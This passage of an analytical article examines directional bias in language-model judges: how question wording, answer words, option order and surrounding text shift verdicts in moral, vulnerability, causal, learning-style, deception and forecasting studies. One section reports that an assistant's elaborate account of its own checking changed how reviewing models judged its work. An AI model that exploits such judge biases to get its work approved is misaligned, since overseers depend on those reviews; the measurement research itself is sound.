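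The decision often added little information to the stated probability. Including it reduced the error of a statistical prediction by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That conclusion holds less well for heart disease, where the reduction was 10% to 18% for GPT-5 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

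Decisions usually moved in the same direction as stated probabilities. In nine of the 16 combinations, a higher stated probability reliably went with a shift towards decisions that suit a patient who has the condition. Only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly broke this pattern. Stated probabilities are therefore useful for ranking items, but a figure near 50% does not necessarily mean the verdict was almost a toss-up.

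Stated probabilities can also rank items less well than token probabilities. On CheXpert, the chest X-ray set from the MedGemma example, MedGemma-27B's average AUC across 14 labels was 0.743 for probabilities it wrote as text and 0.819 for p(yes). Which kind of probability ranked items better varied for the other three models that Wienholt and colleagues tested.

### Yes-or-no answers and graded answers

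An evaluator can also ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, but changing the format may itself shift the model's lean. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared the two formats in five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, at temperature 0. Each model played survey respondents with given backgrounds and judged 210 statements on topics such as abortion and income inequality. It answered either with yes or no or with a rating from 0 (completely oppose) to 10 (completely support). The researchers counted ratings above the midpoint as support and randomly assigned those at the midpoint to support or opposition.

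Support was 74.5% with ratings and 60.7% with yes-or-no answers. When the two answers were digits, it was 65.7% if 1 meant support and 58.7% if 0 did. The statements have no correct answers, so this experiment cannot show which format was more accurate. The researchers also chose the midpoint as the cutoff for support. If a model answers "yes" only when its support is strong, a rating of 6 is consistent with an answer of "no" because the two formats have different thresholds.

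In a second experiment, the same models judged whether 213 human-rated news headlines were positive or negative. They rated 39.9% as positive on a scale from 1 to 6, but only 24.6% when choosing between the neutral labels K and L. Compared with the human ratings, the scale answers had no clear lean, while the two-label answers leaned towards "negative". The evidence for that lean is modest, because its 95% interval only just excluded zero and the models differed widely. When "no" meant positive, the positive share rose to 59.3%, so the choice of answer word mattered even more than the format.

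For graded answers, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between models and people was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and barely changed with temperature. A single rating leaves out how probable the other scores were. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the probability-weighted average of the possible scores was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases.

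## What the lean attaches to: the verdict, the word or the position

A judge can lean towards an answer word rather than the verdict it expresses, as Lu and colleagues' headline experiment showed. A judge that answers "no" to "Does this function have a security flaw? Answer yes or no." has given the verdict "sound", denied what the question proposes, used the word "no" and picked the option printed last. A long run of "no" answers could come from a lean towards any of these, and an ordinary yes-or-no question cannot separate them.

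Reversing the question to "Is this function free of security flaws?" would show whether the judge favours the verdict "sound", but it would not show whether the judge leans towards denial, a particular word or a particular position.

### One function, eight prompts

A crossed design separates the biases by testing every combination of the prompt's features. For one function, the evaluator varies which of two opposite questions to ask, whether A means "yes" or "no", and whether A or B comes first, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. The table shows the verdicts of four hypothetical judges. Each judge's verdicts depend on only one bias.

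| Question | Options, in printed order | Favours "flawed" | Always affirms | Always picks A | Always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a flaw? | A = yes, B = no | flawed | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Has a flaw? | B = no, A = yes | flawed | flawed | flawed | sound |
| Has a flaw? | A = no, B = yes | flawed | flawed | sound | sound |
| Has a flaw? | B = yes, A = no | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed |
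| Free of flaws? | A = yes, B = no | flawed | sound | sound | sound |
| Free of flaws? | B = no, A = yes | flawed | sound | sound | flawed |
| Free of flaws? | A = no, B = yes | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed |
| Free of flaws? | B = yes, A = no | flawed | sound | flawed | sound |

All four judges answer the first prompt with "flawed", so that prompt alone is not enough to tell them apart. Across all eight prompts, the judge that favours "flawed" gives that verdict eight times, and the other three give it four times each.

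A real judge may have several pulls at once, so the evaluator counts how many of the eight answers say "flawed", how many affirm the question, how many are A and how many are the first option. A count of four means no pull. Suppose a judge says "flawed" to every prompt except the fifth and sixth. It says "flawed", affirms the question and picks A six times each, and picks the first option four times. It is therefore pulled equally towards "flawed", affirming and A, but not towards either position.

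The share of "flawed" verdicts for a single function also depends on its code, so the evaluator averages the share over a balanced test set. The directional index δ is twice this average, minus 1. Tendencies to affirm, to choose a particular letter and to choose a particular position cancel out in the average.

The words "yes" and "no" need a separate test, because "yes" cannot sensibly stand for "no". The evaluator can still combine each of the two questions with each of the two orders, which takes four more prompts. A lean towards "yes" in these prompts combines a preference for the word itself with a tendency to affirm. The prompts with letters measure the tendency to affirm, and subtracting it from the lean towards "yes" gives a rough estimate of the preference for the word, assuming the two effects add. Running all twelve prompts on the 628 older kernel samples would take 7,536 requests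 per model.

### Ten models on moral dilemmas

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang applied this design to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas from an earlier study of moral advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models in that study leaned towards "no" even where a logically equivalent question made "yes" the better answer.

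Huang ran the models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million responses. The two main questions differ in one word, with one asking whether the model approves of an action and the other whether it opposes it. He asked each question with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first, then repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B or 1 and 2. The main analysis leaves out two veterinary dilemmas, which several models refused to answer.

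Each pull is a difference in probability, so 0 means no pull and ±1 means that the feature decides every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of about −0.70 towards the word "no", meaning it was about 70 percentage points less likely to endorse an action when endorsing it required "yes" than when it required "no". Such pulls mostly disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced the words, so they were tied to the words rather than to denial in general.

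GPT-5.6-Luna behaved differently. With "yes" and "no" in their usual order, reversing the question revealed a pull of only −0.08. With neutral labels, the model had a pull of 0.42 towards one role (affirming or denying), whichever letter stood for it. The pull had the same sign with all five sets of labels and at all three levels of reasoning, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. Huang calls this "verdict attachment", but the model does not lean towards a fixed verdict such as "flawed", because the verdict it favours changes when the question is reversed.

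The pull of 0.42 depends heavily on the verbs. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" and "oppose", the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the intervals included zero. One possible reason is that the verbs are not exact opposites, as someone undecided can truthfully answer "no" to both. He ran the rewritten questions on only three of the 23 configurations, so the result may not hold for every model. The evidence for pulls towards words and positions is stronger.

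Reasoning removed some pulls but not others. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting reduced a pull towards the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the pull towards "no". Asking the model to reason also did not guarantee that it would, since it typically used only seven tokens of an 8,000-token budget.

### Why a pull can vanish on easy items

A pull has most effect where the model is undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability P that a model endorses an action:

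P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The stance θ is how acceptable the model finds the action, from −1 to +1, and Huang measured it separately with numerical ratings. The susceptibility m is how far the form of the question moves that stance, up in one version and down in the other. The scale s controls how decisive the model is, and when s is small, a slight preference produces a nearly certain answer.

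Suppose m and s are both 0.2. For a dilemma on which the model is evenly divided, θ is 0, and P is 73% in one version and 27% in the other. If θ is 0.8, P is 99.3% in one version and 95.3% in the other. The susceptibility is the same, but the gap between versions has shrunk from 46 percentage points to 4. A test set of clear-cut dilemmas could therefore make a susceptible model look unbiased.

Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no overall pull, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted formula suggests opposing pulls towards "no" and towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the test is a poor measure of its susceptibility.

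GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning is the best candidate for a model with no such pull, since 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls and its m was −0.03. Huang calls it robust in his main text, but in his supplement he says more cautiously that he did not detect a pull. The caution is justified because the interval for m extends to −0.12. With this model's s of 0.30, that would mean a gap of about 20 points on an evenly balanced dilemma.

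Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words, without answer labels, and had models from two families classify the responses. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The decisions agreed well with the numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Free text is therefore a useful check on a forced yes or no, although a long code review may be harder to classify.

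### From dilemmas to facts

The dilemmas have no correct answers, so Huang's results include no true-positive rate or δ. If a model rejects most of the actions under every wording, that may be its view of them rather than an error. The study therefore shows how the form of a question changes the answer, but not whether a judge errs towards one verdict. The effects may also differ in size on factual questions, because their size depends on how many items are close calls.

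Bhatt and Ivanova's *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025) provides separate evidence that factual questions produce such leans. It tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two balanced sets of questions. One set covers properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. In the other, each question follows a sentence of context. For example, the models read that Chao is making Yan's job easier and must say whether Chao is helping Yan. The paper's measure of bias, the share of questions answered yes minus the share answered no, equals δ on a balanced set.

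When the prompt contained only the question and any context, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the first set, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the second. Position cannot explain this, because these prompts listed no answer options. The second set asks both whether Chao is helping and whether Chao is hindering, so a preference for one conclusion probably doesn't explain the lean there either. The lean was therefore towards a word, or towards affirming or denying, and its direction depended on the questions.

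Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether each model has a fixed preference for one word. They measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without a question and subtracted that preference, in log units, from the model's answers. If a fixed preference had caused the lean, this would have removed it. Instead, the average lean on the second set reversed and became slightly larger than before when the prompt included two worked examples. On the first set, the subtraction removed only 56% of the lean. So a word preference measured without a question did not account for the lean in answers to questions. The models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on any model whose token probabilities are available.

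### When the answer word matters more than the item

Some label words can lead a model to choose them whatever the input. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models a few labelled sentences and then a new sentence to label. The models had 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 write text in order, and the other three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several rounds. Guo and Yuan used 20 pairs of label words. For ten of the pairs, they kept the same film-review sentences and changed only the labels, so that "fast" might stand for a positive review and "slow" for a negative one.

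The choice of answer words made a large difference. With "strong" and "weak", all five models worked properly. With "circle" and "square", they answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. With "yes" and "no" and eight examples, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 answered "yes" to every item, while the three diffusion models answered "yes" to about half.

Guo and Yuan then looked at which of the two words each model preferred before it had seen any examples. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed, the collapse was toward the word the model had already preferred. They conclude that most collapses come from a preference for particular tokens. Word frequency was a poor explanation, since the more common word won in only seven of 14 cases.

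The 33 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the collapses went the same way. In the researchers' results for eight examples in alternating order, 52 combinations collapsed with readable answers, and 48 of these favoured the word for the positive class. Always predicting that word would be right for 92% of them, compared with 73% for the models' initial preferences on the overlapping set of 45. The alternating prompts also begin with a positive example, so the word's role or its place among the examples may have contributed.

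Examples in the prompt can reverse a model's initial preference. One diffusion model, iLLaDA, leaned towards "safe" over "unsafe" without examples, but answered "unsafe" every time in all 51 conditions with at least four examples. An evaluator therefore has to measure the preference in the prompt that the judge will use, as with Bhatt and Ivanova's models.

The word that names an option can also override its written definition. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested models such as Jev, which choose among named options, each defined by a sentence saying when it applies. Swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" changed 50.5% of Jev's answers. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) also cite this result in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*.

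This does not mean that Jev prefers "yes". If the count is of changes in the chosen definition, a model that always follows the definitions would have no changes. A model that always answers "yes" would change on every item, but so would a model that goes by the ordinary meaning of the names. The swapped prompt is also contradictory, since "yes" now stands for "this does not apply", and few users would write such a prompt.

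Option names may do more than shift a threshold. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that when Sun and colleagues replaced the option names 0 and 1 with "no" and "yes", keeping the definitions identical, Jev's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.58. A constant pull towards one word would have moved every score by the same amount and left the AUC unchanged, so the names must have changed how Jev ranked the items.

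In an audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a lean toward a position is easily confused with a lean toward a word. They gave decision models 1,508 pairs of sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, then swapped the sentences and asked again. In the most extreme case, the probability of identifying the more stereotypical sentence was 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is about 0.50, which looks neutral. The researchers attribute the answers to position, but a model that always says "yes" would produce the same result, because the question always asks about sentence 1. Asking whether sentence 2 is more stereotypical would separate the two explanations.

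### When the rest of the prompt moves the threshold

A lean towards a verdict can also grow while the question, the words and their order stay the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with restaurant recommendations, only the assistant's account of its own checking and the labels on the evidence changed. The researchers considered whether a more elaborate account might make the reviewing model gullible, so that it missed more errors, or suspicious, so that it rejected more correct work.

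The results support suspicion as an explanation only in the three open-weight models; the two Claude models showed no reliable change. All five models still caught nearly every error, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. Across the five models, each step towards a more elaborate account multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44. A constant preference for the word "reject" cannot explain this rise in rejections, because the answer words were the same under every account.

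The models' explanations suggest that missing restaurant names were part of the reason. When the evidence did not name the restaurant, the models cited this problem in about 60% of their false alarms. Naming the restaurants eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third of what they had been. False alarms still rose with the account in the open-weight models, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-next-80b. In many of the remaining false alarms, the model treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed.

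Chen and colleagues argue that claims of verification, rather than length, caused the effect, partly because the longest account did not produce the most false alarms. That argument is weak, since the rates for Qwen3-next-80b differed only slightly (98% against 96%) and the accounts grew longer as they claimed more. The evidence of each error was always visible, so the experiment does not show whether an elaborate account could hide a subtler error.

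### What this means for the kernel-code leans

Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel test did not separate these causes. The question in both prompts is whether the code is vulnerable, so a model that favours the verdict "vulnerable" and a model that tends to answer yes would give the same answers.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini leaned in opposite directions on the same questions, so no feature of the prompt can explain both leans unless the two models respond to it differently. Naming a weakness type in the prompt reversed Mistral's lean, so a fixed preference for one answer word or position cannot explain that change. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, text around the item changed the lean, but not in a consistent direction, since the same hint made CodeLlama lean further towards "vulnerable".

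The two strongest leans could still be caused by the verdict, affirmation, the answer word or its position. The word could still be a cause in DeepSeek-R1 even though the model reasons before it answers, because reasoning weakened the pull of "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not clearly weaken it in Sonnet 4.6.

Asking DeepSeek-R1 whether each of the 628 older samples is free of vulnerabilities, with the answer options in the same order, would further narrow down what the lean attaches to. If the model favours the verdict "vulnerable", it will mostly answer "no", and its δ will stay near +92. If it favours affirming, the word "yes" or the first option, it will mostly call the code safe, and its δ will move to about −92. In that case, a developer who replaced "Is this vulnerable?" with "Is this safe?" would find that the tool flags almost none of the code instead of nearly all of it.

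## Opposite leanings in other kinds of judgement

Language models also lean heavily towards one answer when they judge causal claims, students' habits and possible lies, but their accuracy isn't always near chance. Some of these judges clearly distinguish the two classes despite favouring one answer, while others give the same answer almost every time.

### Causal claims: a strong lean with real discrimination

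Chang gave five models 100 short scenarios, each with a claim that one thing caused another. The evidence justified the claim in 50 of them. In the table, the proposition is "this causal claim is valid", and J and δ are in percentage points.

| Model | Valid claims, accepted | Invalid claims, rejected | Accuracy | J | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% | +100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 95% | +90 | −10 |
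| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% | +90 | −10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 80% | +60 | −40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 68% | +36 | −56 |

Four of the five models lean against the proposition, and none leans towards it. Claude 3.5 Haiku made 32 errors, of which 30 were rejections of valid claims. But it accepted valid claims ten times as often as invalid ones (40% against 4%), so it still performed well above chance, with a d′ of about 1.5. If its evidence for valid and invalid claims follows two bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between them would raise its accuracy from 68% to about 77%.

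The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 26% to 55% for Haiku's 40% and 45% to 74% for Sonnet's 60%. Both models clearly do worse on valid claims than on invalid ones, but the test doesn't establish that Haiku rejects more valid claims than Sonnet.

*CausalT5k* reports the same rates from a 100-item set of the same kind, but Chang describes his test as a subset of that benchmark, so neither paper independently replicates the other. Chang's table lists the model that accepted 60% of valid claims as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while *CausalT5k* lists it as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

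Chang associates the rejections with safety training but concedes that a model's answers alone cannot show whether the lean comes from that stage or from the earlier training data.

A larger test in *CausalT5k* shows why both class rates matter. It contains 1,360 causal claims, and the correct answer to all of them is no. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly accepted 1.5%, the lowest share among six models, while GPT-5.2 accepted 3.7%. A judge that rejected every claim would accept 0% and score better than all six. If Chang's label is right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the model that rejected 40% of valid claims, so its tendency to reject claims may explain part of its success here.

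A model can also score low on one class because it often gives a third answer. Chang found that GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of invalid claims about what would have happened in different circumstances, compared with 75% for GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that the scenario leaves the matter open, to 92% of the items. Its 20% therefore does not show a lean towards "valid", although one of Chang's summaries lists it as a case of accepting invalid claims.

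### Learning styles: opposite leans on the same students

The models in Chang's test all leaned the same way or not at all. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) found two models that leaned in opposite directions on the same items, as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini did on kernel code. The two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, read conversations between 153 undergraduates and a problem-solving chatbot and inferred how each student prefers to learn. The students' questionnaire responses served as the correct answers.

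For each student, the models chose one category from each of three pairs. Active learners try things out, and reflective learners think them over first. Sensing learners prefer concrete facts, and intuitive learners prefer abstract ideas. Sequential learners go step by step, and global learners start from the overall picture. The table treats the first category in each pair as the positive class, so the proposition for the first pair is "this student is an active learner". The prompts contained no worked examples, and the temperature was 0.

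| Pair | Model | First category, right | Second category, right | Accuracy | J | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or reflective | GPT-4o | 23 of 80 (29%) | 65 of 73 (89%) | 57.5% | +17.8 | −60.3 |
| Active or reflective | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 of 80 (98%) | 3 of 73 (4%) | 52.9% | +1.6 | +93.4 |
| Sensing or intuitive | GPT-4o | 96 of 114 (84%) | 11 of 39 (28%) | 69.9% | +12.4 | +56.0 |
| Sensing or intuitive | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 107 of 114 (94%) | 5 of 39 (13%) | 73.2% | +6.7 | +81.0 |
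| Sequential or global | GPT-4o | 90 of 98 (92%) | 13 of 55 (24%) | 67.3% | +15.5 | +68.2 |
| Sequential or global | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92 of 98 (94%) | 6 of 55 (11%) | 64.1% | +4.8 | +83.0 |

On the first pair, the two accuracies are less than five points apart, but GPT-4o called 31 students active and Gemini called 148. GPT-4o shows some skill, with a 95% interval for J of about 6 to 30 points. Gemini's interval is about −4 to +7, so its verdicts could be unrelated to the students' answers.

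Accuracy looks better on the other two pairs mainly because the classes are unequal in size. Since 114 of the 153 students were sensing learners, a judge that always answered "sensing" would score 74.5%, more than either model did.

GPT-4o also leans differently from pair to pair. It favours the second category when the choice is active or reflective and the first category in the other two pairs, so a single label such as "skeptical" would not describe it. Gemini favours the category that the researchers name first in all three pairs. If their prompt lists the options in the same order, a preference for the first option could explain all of Gemini's leans, and reversing the order would test this. That preference does not explain GPT-4o's leans, because it chose "reflective", the second category, for most students.

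Adding 60 labelled conversations to the prompt reversed GPT-4o's lean on the active–reflective pair. The model then identified 55 of 80 active learners and 30 of 73 reflective ones, so δ went from −60 to +28 points, while accuracy fell only from 57.5% to 55.6%. On the sensing–intuitive pair, the examples strengthened its lean, and it identified 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones.

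Zamanifard and colleagues suggest that the lean towards "sensing" and "sequential" may reflect both the mix of students in their sample and patterns in the models' training data. The mix of students can only matter when the prompt contains examples, because otherwise the models have no information about how common each category was among these students. But the models also leaned this way without examples.

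The conversations may also contain little evidence about learning style. The average student sent about 11 messages, and the questionnaire measures what students say about themselves. A low J could then result from missing evidence in the text, in which case a better model would not necessarily score higher.

### Deception: when the text may not hold the answer

Studies of lie detection help show whether a judge is weak or an item is uninformative, because researchers have also trained classifiers on the same texts. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) built DEFABEL, a collection for which people argued in favour of a given statement and reported whether they believed it. A text counts as deceptive if its author argued against their own belief, even if every fact in it is correct.

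The table compares the English part of DEFABEL (327 deceptive and 327 truthful texts) with DEC_OP, an existing set of 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 truthful opinions. The proposition being judged is "the author is lying". The four language models received a simple prompt without examples. The trained classifier was BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

| Model | DEFABEL: deceptive, right | DEFABEL: truthful, right | DEFABEL: accuracy | DEC_OP: deceptive, right | DEC_OP: truthful, right | DEC_OP: accuracy |
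|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 81% | 52% | 59% | 93% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 94% | 52% | 23% | 96% | 59% |
| Qwen-14B | 2% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 87% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 55% |
| BERT, trained on the set | 45% | 53% | 48% | 79% | 86% | 83% |

All four language models lean towards "truthful" on both sets. On DEFABEL they are also near chance, but so is the trained classifier, and simpler classifiers that used counts of particular kinds of words did no better, so the texts may not show who is lying. On DEC_OP, BERT's 83% accuracy shows that the texts do contain usable information, so Qwen-14B's 51% is a failure of the judge. Mistral-7B can distinguish lies from truths in the same texts, with a J of 52 points, but it leans towards "truthful", with a δ of −34.

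GPT-4o-mini also showed some skill on DEC_OP that its accuracy doesn't reflect. It flagged about 10% of the deceptive texts but 1% of the truthful ones. On a separate part of the set, it caught 3% of the deceptive texts with the simple prompt and 41% with detailed instructions. When the researchers added four labelled examples, two of them lies, that resembled the text being judged, it caught 62%. With these examples, it was also right on 89% of the truthful texts, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 76%.

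Velutharambath and colleagues propose that training models to be helpful makes them trust what they read. They did not test the models as they were before that training, so their results cannot confirm this. Their error analysis suggests that reliance on poor cues also contributes. When Mistral-7B wrongly accepted a deceptive text, it often cited factual accuracy, an honest tone or personal conviction. None of these shows that an author is sincere, and DEFABEL deliberately separates sincerity from factual accuracy.

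The same model can lean the other way when it reasons first. On a set of 400 texts, half of them deceptive, Mistral-7B gave these results:

| Prompt | Deceptive, right | Truthful, right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 21.5% | 77.0% | 49.2% |
| Detailed | 34.8% | 66.1% | 50.4% |
| Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 93.2% | 4.8% | 49.2% |

The first and last rows have the same accuracy, but δ is −55.5 points in one and +88.4 in the other. Most of the change came with the reasoning; the detailed instructions alone moved the rates much less. Helpfulness training therefore can't determine the direction by itself. The reversal also depends on the model. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama leaned towards "truthful" under every prompt the researchers tried, with or without reasoning.

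Published results sometimes show that a model gave every item the same verdict, but not which verdict it gave. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested models on 320 videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked. The speakers lied in half of the videos. From the video alone, LLaVA-NEXT-Video had an accuracy of 50.00% and an average F1 of 33.33. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a judge identifies with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right. A judge that gives every item in a balanced set the same verdict has an F1 of 66.67 for that class and 0 for the other, which average 33.33. The model therefore gave the same answer for every video, but the average doesn't show whether that answer was "lying" or "truthful".

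When the researchers added a transcript, accuracy and F1 both became 50.31. An F1 that high at this accuracy means the collapse had ended and the model divided its verdicts fairly evenly between the classes. It got 161 videos right instead of 160, so accuracy barely changed.

These models are all old, so the studies show that the lean towards "truthful" can occur but give little evidence of how common it is in current models.

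### Forecasts: what an "optimism" score measures

A forecast is a probability, and its outcome may be unknown for years, so an evaluator often has no class rates to compare. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use inverted pairs instead. They ask a model for the probability that, for example, a student passes an exam, and separately for the probability that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their score, called Skew, is the excess:

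Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The test covered 16 models from eight providers and 60 scenarios, with a positive Skew defined as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen models were optimistic, from +4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and two were pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). In another 15 scenarios that stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model's offset was zero. The models can therefore copy a stated figure or subtract it from 100, and the offset appears when they have to supply the figure themselves.

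"Optimism" is a misleading name for a positive Skew, because the formula treats success and failure alike. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure has a Skew of +10, and so does one that answers 40% and 70%. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, which would count as pessimism.

A positive Skew shows that a model overstates the chance of whichever event the question names. This resembles the tendency to affirm in the moral-dilemma study. GPT-5.4-mini's estimates averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure, so it scored +13.1 while treating the two as almost equally likely. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that its score comes from inflating both estimates.

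By contrast, they conclude that Sonnet 4.6 underrates opportunities but judges failure almost accurately. They base this on its average estimates, which were about 43% for success and 49% for failure. However, the scenarios have no known outcomes, so an average close to 50% is not evidence of accuracy.

### How assistant training changes the score

To find out where the offset comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 raw models with the versions their developers had trained as assistants. The score rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points, and fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points. Gemma-2-2b's score rose from −17.5 to +36.0. Mistral-Small-24B's fell by 2.8 points, but its raw version gave a readable answer only about 11% of the time.

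The comparison holds the model's size and earlier training fixed, so it is good evidence that assistant training changes the lean. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that this training sets the sign. The sign changed in only six of the 11 pairs, and one of those changes, for Qwen3-14B, was from +16.1 to −0.1. Pairs from one family are also not independent tests if their developer trained them in similar ways, so the fall in all five Qwen pairs is better evidence about Qwen's training than about assistant training in general.

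Qwen's training increased the bias in two of the five pairs, although the paper describes it as reducing the bias. Qwen3-1.7B went from −12.4 to −21.4, and Qwen3-4B from +0.4 to −15.5. Anthropic's larger models are the only pessimistic ones among the 16 models in the main comparison, but these scores show that the pattern does not hold for the assistants in this one.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewards helpfulness and Qwen's puts more weight on truthfulness, but they did not test this hypothesis.

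A model's score barely depended on language. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, each model's score kept the same sign in all six. The score depended much more on the task. In a small trial with seven models and ten scenarios, rating the importance of opportunities and of risks gave scores of +16 to +42 points. Rating how strongly to recommend acting and not acting gave scores of −13 to −69 points for six of the seven models. By the same arithmetic as before, these negative scores mean that the models recommended both courses weakly, not that they preferred to do nothing.

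### Forecasts with known outcomes

Directional bias can be measured directly on questions whose outcomes are now known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, collected 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes". The signed error is that probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It averaged +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini, so all three models overestimated "yes" on average, GPT-4o by about 12 percentage points.

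All three models lean towards predicting that the named event will happen, which is like a positive Skew. A "yes" on Metaculus can be good or bad news, so this lean is not optimism.

It is less clear whether these forecasts are informative. Spiro uses the Brier score, the average squared error, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The models scored 0.161 to 0.183, and the Metaculus community scored 0.084. But the models were newer than many of the questions and may have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, GPT-4o scored 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, little better than always answering 50%, while Claude scored 0.212. These scores understate the models' skill, since the flagged questions include some that the models may have answered well by reasoning. Their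 real skill probably lies between the two sets of scores.

Spiro also reports that the models' signed errors correlate at 0.77 on average, and concludes that the models behave like one forecaster with some noise. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the same outcome enters every model's error. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolved yes, their signed errors would still correlate at 0.75. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no.

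### Why a skewed probability is not a collapsed verdict

A model can overstate every probability and still distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If it adds 10 points to each forecast, four events with true probabilities of 15%, 30%, 70% and 85% get forecasts of 25%, 40%, 80% and 95%. No verdict changes at a threshold of 50%. But if the true probabilities are 42%, 44%, 46% and 48%, the same 10 points change all four verdicts from no to yes. The effect of a skew on verdicts depends on how many forecasts lie near the threshold. A very small skew can therefore cause a collapse, as with the hypothetical judge that gave "yes" a probability of 0.52 on every item.

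In Cho and Koshiyama's experiments, the estimates responded to the content. Replacing one sentence of favourable background with an unfavourable one lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by an average of 20.5 points, about twice its Skew of +10.0, and Sonnet 4.6's by 25.8 points. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on kernel code, by contrast, were nearly the same whether or not the code contained the flaw.

Signed errors can be roughly compared with δ. If half of the questions had resolved yes, GPT-4o's average forecast would have been about 62%. A program that answered yes to each question with the probability GPT-4o gave would then have a yes-rate of 62% and a δ of +24 points, far below the +92 of DeepSeek-R1 without a hint. If the program instead answered yes whenever the forecast was above 50%, δ could be larger or smaller, and calculating it would require the individual forecasts.

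## When a one-sided judge is the right one

On a balanced test set, half the items are positive, and accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Real use seldom meets either condition. For example, most functions in a working program have no security flaw, and a missed flaw can let an attacker in, while a false alarm means some extra reading for a developer. A judge suited to this work may strongly favour one verdict on a balanced test and still be the best choice. Medical protocols for stroke and sepsis also deliberately allow false alarms so that doctors miss fewer emergencies, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*.

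### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a function has a flaw, given everything the judge knows about it. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected costs of the two answers are:

cost of yes = (1 − p) × C_false alarm

cost of no = p × C_miss

Yes is the cheaper answer when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule:

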